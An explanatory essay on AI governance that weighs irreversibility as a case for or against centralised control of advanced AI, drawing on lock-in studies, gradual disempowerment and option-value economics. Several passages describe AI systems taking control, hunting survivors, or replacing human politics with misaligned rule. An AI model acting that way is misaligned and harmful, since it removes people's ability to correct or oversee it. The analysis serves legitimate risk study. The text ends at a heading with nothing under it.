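# Irreversibility and the case for and against centralised control of advanced AI

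## The dispute and the steps of the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the study of how laws, institutions and agreements shape the building and use of AI. A central dispute in the field is whether anyone should have the power to stop or direct the development of advanced AI. The main issue is irreversibility. Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could do irreparable harm, and conclude that governments should halt the work or tightly control it while they still can. Critics reply that a power strong enough to stop everyone might itself never end, and that it would prevent societies from finding their errors by letting many people try many things.

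Supporters of a halt argue that it is safer to stop AI development needlessly than to build a system society cannot control, because development can restart but society may not get a second chance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that humanity should not build systems that could cause extinction until it has "justified confidence in a positive outcome", which they acknowledge might take decades of research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for developers to pause as soon as possible, so that the United States has time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

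Critics argue that stopping AI is itself the step that nobody can take back. A body able to halt AI everywhere would have to watch every large computing centre and overrule any firm or government that wished to resume, and it would judge for itself when the danger had passed. Even a fairly mild proposal for American legislation drew a version of this complaint in late 2026. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker write-up openly hostile to the proposal, reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He said the proposal's author had spent pages on aligning AI (making its aims match those of people) and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He added that rules only large firms can afford to follow let those firms write the rules. The complaint reflects an older preference for what the writer Virginia Postrel calls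 dynamism, an order that values experiment, competition and discovery, over stasis, which values stability and control.

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has expressed both fears. In September 2026, he warned that AI could go very badly if humans lose control of the future to it, or if power concentrates in a single person or company. The Free Press Journal reported the remark in *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

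### Terms

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

An outcome or decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or if undoing it is possible in principle but too difficult in practice. The second condition matters for AI because someone could in principle delete every copy of a trained model published on the internet, but nobody could find them all. Irreversible outcomes can also be good, such as the eradication of smallpox, which doctors intended to be permanent.

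An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent loss of better futures. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a ruling group become so stable that later people cannot change them. A worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow would be both, even if nobody died in establishing it. Someone who fears runaway AI and someone who fears a permanent AI police can therefore fear the same kind of loss, perhaps of the same size.

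Centralised control is power over whether and how anyone builds advanced AI, in the hands of one authority or of a few acting together.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read through, and is written in Lean, a programming language that can check each logical step. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking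 programs had accepted it. In October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming answers to 377 open mathematical questions. Mint's column *Data-centre slowdown*, which gives those figures, also argues that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the systems available to them remain modest. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can check the answer, so these results are weaker evidence about AI's abilities in work that can't be checked in a comparable way.

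The developers themselves had begun to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slower pace of improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that work on the risks needed time to catch up. The same month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on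 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither company asked for a general stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who would decide, and what they would forbid

People who speak of "controlling AI" can mean quite different arrangements. Four recur in the debate.

| Form | Who decides | What they forbid | When the restriction ends |
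|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | States, by treaty | Developing more capable AI anywhere | After a fixed time, or once stated conditions hold |
| Licensing | A regulator, case by case | Training or releasing a powerful model without approval | For each model, on approval |
| Single project | One government, or several jointly | Rival projects | When those who run the project choose |
| Pacing rules | A legislature, a regulator, or companies by agreement | Advancing faster than the rule allows | When the waiting period runs out or safeguards catch up |

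Barnett and Scher separate the halt from the means of imposing it. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop dangerous AI work on demand, including ways to monitor the specialised chips on which developers train large models. They think that wanting the switch should be uncontroversial, even among people who doubt the need for a halt. A critic of central power would object to the switch itself, because once it exists, whoever runs it has the power that the critic fears, even before using it.

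A single project would concentrate control without waiting. In the version that Barnett and Scher examine, the United States government races to build advanced AI first and then uses its lead to control AI development worldwide. They reject this approach and rate its risks of war, loss of control of the AI and harmful lock-in as high. An argument for waiting therefore does not support a single project, although both would concentrate control.

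Proposals often combine licensing with pacing rules. Amodei proposes that government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test the most advanced models, and that the government be able to block releases and even internal training. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, and that an official agency would set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei offers no figures.

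OpenAI's proposal also has thresholds, but the developers would agree on them among themselves. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the Chilean-edited news site Diario TI wrote that the main difference between the two companies was who decides, the developers or the law. It also noted that OpenAI had not said who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Voluntary thresholds of this kind hardly amount to centralised control unless the firms can hold one another to them. A statute that binds only American firms centralises control only within the United States.

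### Six steps

The argument from irreversibility to central control runs through six claims:

1. Some outcomes of advanced AI would be permanent.
2. Permanence under uncertainty makes waiting valuable, because those who wait can still go ahead later, while those who go ahead may be unable to turn back.
3. Waiting teaches people what they need to know about the danger or its remedy.
4. Waiting costs less than it protects.
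5. Only central control can secure the wait, since a single developer who carries on could undo the restraint of all the rest.
6. Those who hold the control can later lift it, and will.

The conclusion that a central authority should hold back advanced AI for now depends on every step of the argument. If people could repair any harm AI did, they could learn from failures as they have with most technologies. If waiting taught them nothing, they would face the same risk afterwards. If the delay did more harm than good, it would be a mistake however well the authority enforced it. If companies could restrain themselves by agreement, the authority would be unnecessary. And if the authority could never be dissolved, the delay would never end. Someone might still prefer permanent control to the risk of extinction, but since both outcomes would be irreversible, they could no longer defend control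 as a way to keep options open.

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument asks. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of six independent claims should be only about 53 per cent sure of all six (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). The claims above are not independent, and a policy may be worth adopting on less than even odds when the stakes are large enough, so the figure refutes nothing. A better test weighs the stakes as well. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead now ends in permanent catastrophe, *q* the chance that the time gained would let people prevent it, and *s* the chance that the control holds everywhere. Let *L* be the loss in such a catastrophe and *C* the cost of delay. Finally, let *r* be the chance of permanent central control that the policy adds to whatever chance existed without it, and *K* the loss that such permanent control would bring. On a plain expected-value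 reckoning, control is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *K*.

Advocates of control usually stress the size of *L*. But if permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, *K* may be about as large. If the two are roughly equal and the losses from delay are small by comparison, the case for the policy depends on whether *p* × *q* × *s* is greater than *r*. If, for illustration, *p* is 20 per cent and *q* and *s are each 50 per cent, their product is 5 per cent, and the policy fails if it raises the chance of permanent control by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is much less bad than extinction can accept a higher *r*.

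Few participants accept or reject every step of the argument. Amodei agrees that the dangers are serious and that extra time would be useful, but he thinks a full stop would forgo great benefits and let authoritarian states build the technology first. For the same reasons, he accepts a short delay but not a long one. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. But if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Altman and Brockman also want limits, but they value competition between companies because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

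Even advocates of a halt are guarded about whether control would end. Barnett and Scher give their preferred policy a "low" risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but a "mid" risk of bad lock-in, the same rating they give the light-touch regulation of 2025. In the inequality, this puts *r* near zero, because they judge that a halt would leave the risk of lock-in about where it was. These ratings are their own judgement, and a critic like Le Pogam would dispute the lock-in rating first.

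### Where opinions on AI risk part

Much of the public dispute looks like a clash of values, with caution on one side and liberty or progress on the other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied where people actually disagree, using the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's opinions on AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements.

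This gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The researchers compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairs, and the models classified the two conclusions as contradictory in 82 per cent of them. The researchers then used the models to search for the roots of each contradiction, meaning the disagreements that did not depend on another disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 28.6 per cent of the premises but 40.1 per cent of the roots, and forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises but 25.7 per cent of the roots. Claims about present facts and claims about values each made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises, with values making up 11.1 per cent of the roots.

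Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have represented the interviews fairly. However, the sample is narrower than the debate. It consists of guests on one programme that leans towards science and technology, and Koçak and colleagues sorted opinions about the dangers of AI, not about who should have the power to stop it. Values may well matter more in disputes about who should have that power.

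One of their pairs addresses the central issue in the six steps, through the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, with countermeasures following each breakthrough as they have before. He also expects discoveries to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers that past countermeasures worked because people survived the failures, and that an existential failure allows no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. Yampolskiy also compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of work will produce. If he is right, waiting can never supply the missing knowledge, and a precautionary halt would have to be permanent.

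## Which outcomes of advanced AI could be permanent

Yampolskiy's remark that an existential failure allows no second chance is true of extinction. But writers on AI also describe several outcomes that people would survive as permanent, and the survivors might be able to reverse them. The argument for centralised control begins with the claim that some outcomes would be permanent, so it matters which ones would be and what would make them last.

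The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential list in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He measures failure against technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. An existential catastrophe can then take four forms:

- Human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
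- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good or because progress levels off and never resumes.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them for ever.

Bostrom counts a permanent end to progress as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lives in comfort. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could therefore be an existential catastrophe if humanity could not reach technological maturity without such AI. A thirty-year ban would only delay humanity, so it would not count as one. Anyone who uses Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe to argue for centralised control therefore cannot treat a permanent halt as a safe fallback.

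Bostrom classified the kinds of loss but not the reasons why nobody could reverse them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic from existential disasters by whether people can recover. A disaster that affects a tenth of the world's population is catastrophic, but not existential if people can eventually recover. They add that learning from an existential failure is impossible by definition, yet they also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. People living under such a regime could still learn what the mistake was, but they would lack the power to correct it.

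An outcome can last for three reasons. After extinction, nobody is left to undo anything. Under an entrenched regime, or under AI systems that have taken control, people may want change but those in power prevent it. And sometimes nobody forbids change, but so many people, firms and states would have to act together that starting alone would leave any of them too much worse off. Only extinction is irreversible by definition. In the other cases, permanence depends on who holds power and whether people can coordinate, and both could change.

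### When nobody is left

Extinction is the most clearly permanent outcome, though perhaps also the hardest to bring about. People live in many places and in very different conditions, and some could adapt to a disaster that killed most of the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks one kind of path to extinction into steps. A dangerous process involving AI must do real damage, the damage must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, and survival or recovery must fail. Each step needs its own evidence. An AI system that excels in a test, or even one that causes a serious accident, is evidence only for the early steps.

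MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. The dangers they list include engineered pathogens that spread fast, lie dormant and kill nearly everyone they infect. They write that without substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth. The survivors might rebuild, so the damage to civilisation might not be permanent.

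AI systems that had taken control could seek out and attack survivors, which a disease cannot do. Whether they would do so depends on their goals and on whether the survivors could still interfere with them. If they left people alive but powerless, that outcome would last only as long as the systems could keep power.

Opinion surveys often do not separate human extinction from permanent disempowerment. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from a failure to control AI at 10 per cent or more. Because the question combined the two outcomes, the answers do not show how many researchers thought extinction alone was that likely.

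### When those in power prevent change

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve itself and pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person. Not all advanced AI would meet this definition, but AI could meet it and still fall well short of superintelligence. The paper claims that such a long-lasting institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to create one.

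The institution first has to preserve its goals. Written laws record little of what their authors thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them to new cases. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole artificial mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, and consult it about new cases. Engineers can copy software exactly and check the copies against one another to repair damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five copies about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies would make such an error about 30 times rarer. The errors would not be independent if one earthquake could destroy all the copies in a data centre, so the institution would keep copies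 all over the world.

A dominant institution also needs loyal staff. Dictators have always relied on soldiers, police and officials who could desert them, and AGI could do all of that work. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability. It could forbid competing systems, which would give it time to use slow and expensive methods to check its own. It might also accept AI whose values were only close to those of its founders, since human successors would probably stray further.

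Even a loyal AI has to keep learning to act competently, and learning could shift its values, as it does in people. For an important decision, the institution could therefore start up several copies of the AI in its original state, explain the facts to each in a different order, and compare their judgements. If an argument kept producing disagreement, the institution could keep its systems from encountering it. At the extreme, it could end philosophy, and even all technological change, so that no unfamiliar case ever came up. The result would be Bostrom's permanent stagnation. The option of stagnating completely makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years.

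Finally, the institution must be able to stop any rival from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's great powers agreed to set it up and arm it. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. One AI watcher per person would be enough, though they think much less monitoring would probably do.

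By their figures, computing power at least comparable to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years of such decline, the yearly cost would be more than $100 trillion at the slowest rate and about $2 trillion at the fastest. Total surveillance by human-level AI therefore depends on much cheaper computing or a much richer world, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to bring both.

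They are more confident that the institution could preserve its goals and resist rivals than that its AI would stay loyal. They say that a more powerful alien civilisation or a physical event affecting the whole universe could still end the arrangement, and that usable resources will eventually run out. Their main worry about human opponents is computer security, since a single attack might cause trouble everywhere in a highly centralised world. They also allow that all careful moral thinking might eventually reach similar conclusions, in which case an institution that permitted such thinking could not preserve just any values.

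Finnveden and colleagues also suggest it might be good to secure basic human rights for a very long time, or to build institutions that could be changed only by, for example, a democratic vote. Under such institutions, future generations could not abolish elections but could use them to correct almost anything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe decisions that could have lasting effects. Two countries might give AI systems the power to enforce a treaty, then be unable to leave it even if both came to regret it. Religious believers might use new technology to make their own faith, or their children's, much harder to lose. Major powers might create a world government to manage rapid technological change, and its constitution could last for an extremely long time, which is what critics of central control fear.

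MacAskill and Moorhouse's most literal example of a permanent outcome is the settlement of space. They calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Nobody could easily catch up with whoever went first. If settled star systems are also easier to defend than to attack, the first division of the stars would be permanent. They think defenders would probably have the advantage, but they know of no standard analysis of this.

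They also loosen the idea of permanence by asking how much a decision changes the expected value of the future, rather than whether it removes every possibility of recovery. By this measure, a worldwide tyranny with a one in a thousand chance of ever falling would be a grave loss, nearly as bad as a tyranny with no chance of falling. Such a loss can therefore stand in for *L* or *K* in the earlier inequality without being strictly irreversible, as long as the calculation includes the chance of recovery.

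### When too many would have to act together

Some opportunities disappear without anyone intending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share its power with the other. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The chance to make this agreement would disappear once one country had won, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

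In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the future through many small steps, without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough in AI. Governments, economies and cultures have so far needed people to take part. As AI became cheaper and more capable, firms and ministries would willingly hand over one task after another. Each transfer might be sensible, and nobody would decide to give up human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this process, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford basic necessities.

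Competition would make reliance on AI hard to reverse. A firm that went back to human staff would lose business to firms that kept using AI, and a state that gave up AI in its armed forces or industry would fall behind its rivals. People could understand and dislike what was happening but still have no safe way to withdraw on their own.

Coordination problems are not always permanent, however. In 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night. No driver could safely have switched alone, but a government could order everyone to switch at once. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, among other remedies. A strong public authority could do most to prevent or undo this kind of irreversibility. But if governments came to depend on AI more than on their citizens, they might have little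 reason to act.

It is therefore hard to say when gradual disempowerment would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not make it permanent, because people may keep the right to make important decisions, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Influence is permanently lost only when no realistic means of restoring it remains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A long slump or a failure of the systems might prompt people to take back some of the work, but it might also come too late, after everyone had forgotten how to do it.

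### Would a locked-in order last?

Sceptics can point out that no government has ever ruled the whole world, let alone for ever. Hitler's regime was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted twelve, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Nobody has built AI that could run a state without human help. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, acknowledge that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could fix the shape of society for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

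Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell for reasons that AI might remove. Foreign powers conquered some and unsettled others by example. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and if its army consisted of loyal AI, it would not need to worry about disloyal soldiers.

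Succession is a less clear case. Caplan considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and AI systems need not age or die. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators seem to lose power for other reasons first. If so, the reply depends mainly on loyal AI and the absence of rivals, and of these two, Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about the loyalty of AI.

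Errors are even harder to remove. Checking copies of an AI against one another repairs damaged data, but it does not correct a bad policy that every copy follows. Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal AI to make honest mistakes, but think an institution with enough spare copies and resources could survive them. Yet a regime that suppressed inquiry to protect its values would also have fewer ways to notice its mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if such a regime stopped technological progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

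The outcome could be permanent even if AI never becomes loyal enough to keep a regime in power indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI without learning to align it, the most likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than continued human politics. There is also a middle case, though nobody knows how likely it is, in which AI is useful and mostly obedient but never reliable enough to replace the people a government depends on. Regimes would then keep falling much as they always have.

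The two sides differ over whether a regime could keep reducing its risk of falling. A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk stays constant, every regime eventually falls, as the sceptics expect. But if the rulers halve that 1 per cent risk after 20 years, and halve it again every 20 years after that, the regime has about a two in three chance of never falling.

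Finnveden and colleagues think a ruling group could become entrenched without being permanently secure at the start, as long as it was secure enough for a few decades to strengthen its position. The dispute is therefore about whether AI would let rulers keep reducing their risk of losing power, or whether some risk would always remain, for instance from a breach of computer security or from AI systems whose values change as they learn. A constant risk, however small, would eventually end any regime, but if that risk were one in a million each year, the regime would last a million years on average.

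## Why irreversibility can make waiting worthwhile

People accept risks of permanent harm when the expected benefits are large enough. They usually decide by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and going ahead if the total is positive. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, showed that this method can lead people to approve a project when waiting would be better. This happens when the project can't be undone and better information about it is coming.

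Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so developing in the first period also settles the land's use in the second. The owner does not yet know how much development or preservation will be worth in the second period, but will know by the time it starts. An owner who preserves the land now can then choose the better use. An analyst who overlooks this option replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and in effect chooses for both periods at once. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this.

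Quasi-option value is the difference between these two ways of valuing a delay. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting for someone who expects to learn, minus the value of waiting for someone who can still act later but expects to learn nothing:

QOV = *V*(wait and learn) − *V*(wait without learning).

Let *a* be the uncertain payoff from acting in the second period and *b* the payoff from not acting. Everything that happens in the first period cancels out, which leaves

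QOV = E[max(*a*, *b*)] − max(E[*a*], E[*b*]),

where E stands for the expected value. Someone who learns can choose the better option in each case, and someone who does not learn has to choose the option that is better on average. The first can never do worse than the second, so quasi-option value is never negative. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk. A decision-maker who cared only about averages would still have this reason to wait.

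### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 0.9 probability of being harmless. If it is harmless, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is not, deploying it in either period causes a permanent loss of 100. Society can deploy it now or wait one period, after which it will know for certain whether the technology is harmless. For simplicity, benefits in the second period count as much as those in the first.

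| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if harmless | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Never deploy | none | 0 |

The ordinary method is to compare deploying now, worth 8, with never deploying, worth 0, and to deploy because 8 is greater. But waiting and learning is worth 9. A society that waited but learned nothing would do best never to deploy, which is worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 9 − 0 = 9.

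Waiting beats deploying now by only 1, not 9, because a society that waits gives up the 8 it could have had. Traeger shows that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment measures this net gain. His general rule is to go ahead now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value plus what the chance to act later would be worth without any learning. In this example the second amount is zero.

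The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were less than 90, deploying now would be better than waiting. If it were more than 180, the ordinary method would already reject deployment. Quasi-option value reverses the decision to deploy only when the loss is between those two figures. People who fear extinction usually put the loss far above that range, so their case against immediate deployment rests mainly on the size of the loss. Even for them, though, waiting to learn is worth 9 and a permanent ban is worth 0, so quasi-option value is still a reason to prefer a halt that can be lifted over a permanent one.

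Suppose instead that the harmful version causes a loss of 50 in each period and that society can withdraw it after the first period. Deploying now is then worth 4 in the first period (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Society then continues only if the technology has proved harmless, which adds another 9 (0.9 × 10). The total is 13, compared with 9 from waiting. When people can stop the harm, deploying the technology early may be better than waiting.

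Learning matters just as much. If waiting would reveal either the truth or nothing, it would be the better choice only if the chance of learning the truth exceeded 8 in 9, or about 89 per cent. If people could discover the danger only by using the technology, waiting would have no value. The example assumes that people will learn about the danger over time, and whether that holds for AI is a separate question.

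Impatience can also make it better to act now. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Starting now yields an average net gain of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff avoids the failures, but it is better only if society values a benefit in the next period at more than two thirds of the same benefit today.

### When better information favours less caution

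The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Decisions about how fast to develop AI, or how widely to use it, are matters of degree, and for these, expecting better information later is not always a reason to do less now.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) starts from a general test that the economist Larry Epstein gave in 1980. Let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the best expected result that society can still achieve in the second period if it did an amount *x* of some activity in the first and now holds beliefs *π* about the danger. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* measures how a little more activity today changes society's future prospects. Better information calls for less activity today if that slope is a concave function of the beliefs, and for more if it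 is convex. Better information spreads beliefs out, leaving people closer to certain that the activity is dangerous or that it is safe. When the slope is concave, this lowers its average and so makes activity today less attractive.

Gollier and colleagues apply the test to a useful product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on people's total consumption so far. A society that expects to learn more can adjust its later consumption to what it finds. It therefore expects to be better off, which gives it less reason for caution now. But its future is also more variable, because it will react more strongly to good or bad news, and that is a reason to consume less now.

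The balance depends on how people value future consumption, which economists represent by a utility function *v*. Risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, the tendency to save against an uncertain future, is −*v*‴/*v*″. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solve, better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a common family of utility functions, this means that relative risk aversion must be below 1. Estimates of it run from 0.1 to 100, and it would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds.

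In their simulations with relative risk aversion at 0.5, going from no information to the most informative case they tried cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they assumed that nobody could remove the toxin faster than it decayed naturally, consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion at 2, better information could increase first-period consumption, in some cases even when the accumulation was irreversible. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to stay more flexible under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the value of flexibility.

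Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this conclusion goes too far. They argue that Epstein's test and the conditions built on it are sufficient but not necessary for better information to favour caution, so failing them does not prove that it favours boldness. They find that irreversibility favours caution in a wide range of cases, and consider the two genuine exceptions they discuss special and probably unimportant in practice.

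Neither side was modelling AI. If their reasoning applies to AI, the original result fits a one-off, irreversible decision well. An argument for slower development needs more support, because it depends on how the danger builds up with use and how much people would give up now for a safer future.

### The costs of restriction can be permanent too

A restriction can also have effects that cannot be undone. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out. Damage to nature may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that has installed filters to meet a new rule cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before making the rule.

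Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that would cost $2 billion and end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each accumulated ton does $20 of harm a year. In ten years people will learn whether the annual harm per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Adopting the policy now has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so it is worthwhile by the ordinary method, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Yet waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm proves to be $30 is worth $87 million more. Waiting may avoid an unrecoverable $2 billion expense, and this slightly outweighs the harm from the additional pollution.

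Pindyck first assumes that 2 per cent of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 per cent does, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the policy immediately is better than waiting by $162 million. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. If the harm will turn out to be either nothing or $40, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. This is because the good outcome is now better, which increases the regret of having paid for an unnecessary policy.

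Uncertainty about the dangers of AI could therefore favour postponing controls, if ten more years without them were no worse than ten more years of pollution. That assumption is the weak point in any comparison with AI, because Pindyck's society is certain to reach the date when it learns the truth and can still adopt the policy then. If AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe during the delay, society could lose the chance to impose controls. Pindyck also notes that an unknown threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic is a reason to act earlier and more forcefully. But he doubts that this settles how far to go, and asks whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1930 levels.

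The most serious irreversible harm from centralised control would be an authority that could not be removed. Suppose, in the worked example, that the only way to wait is to create such an authority, and that it has some chance of becoming permanent and never allowing the technology. If permanence does no harm beyond the loss of the technology's benefits, waiting is worth 9 times the chance that the authority lifts its ban. Waiting is then the better choice only if that chance exceeds 8 in 9, which means the risk of permanence must be below about 11 per cent. If permanent control were itself a loss of 100, as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the risk would have to be below 1 per cent.

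The limit is that strict because waiting had an advantage of only 1 to begin with. If both losses were 150, the limit would be nearly 4 per cent. As the losses grew, it would approach 10 per cent, the chance of the original catastrophe. The earlier inequality gives the same limit when waiting always reveals the truth and the control always holds.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

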